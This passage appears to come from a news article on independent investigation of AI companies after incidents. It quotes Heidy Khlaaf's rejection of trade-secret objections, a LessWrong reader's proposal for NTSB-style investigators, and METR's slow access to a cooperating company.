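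Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects the companies' usual reason for restricting access, which is to protect trade secrets. She points out that outside assessors already examine nuclear plants and aircraft, whose builders have trade secrets too. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong made a similar comparison with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The reader wanted Congress to consider requiring AI companies to admit investigators after any incident above a set severity. METR's experience supports the idea. Even with the cooperation of the company they were investigating, its staff needed nine days to get into the building and were still learning basic facts on the day they left.
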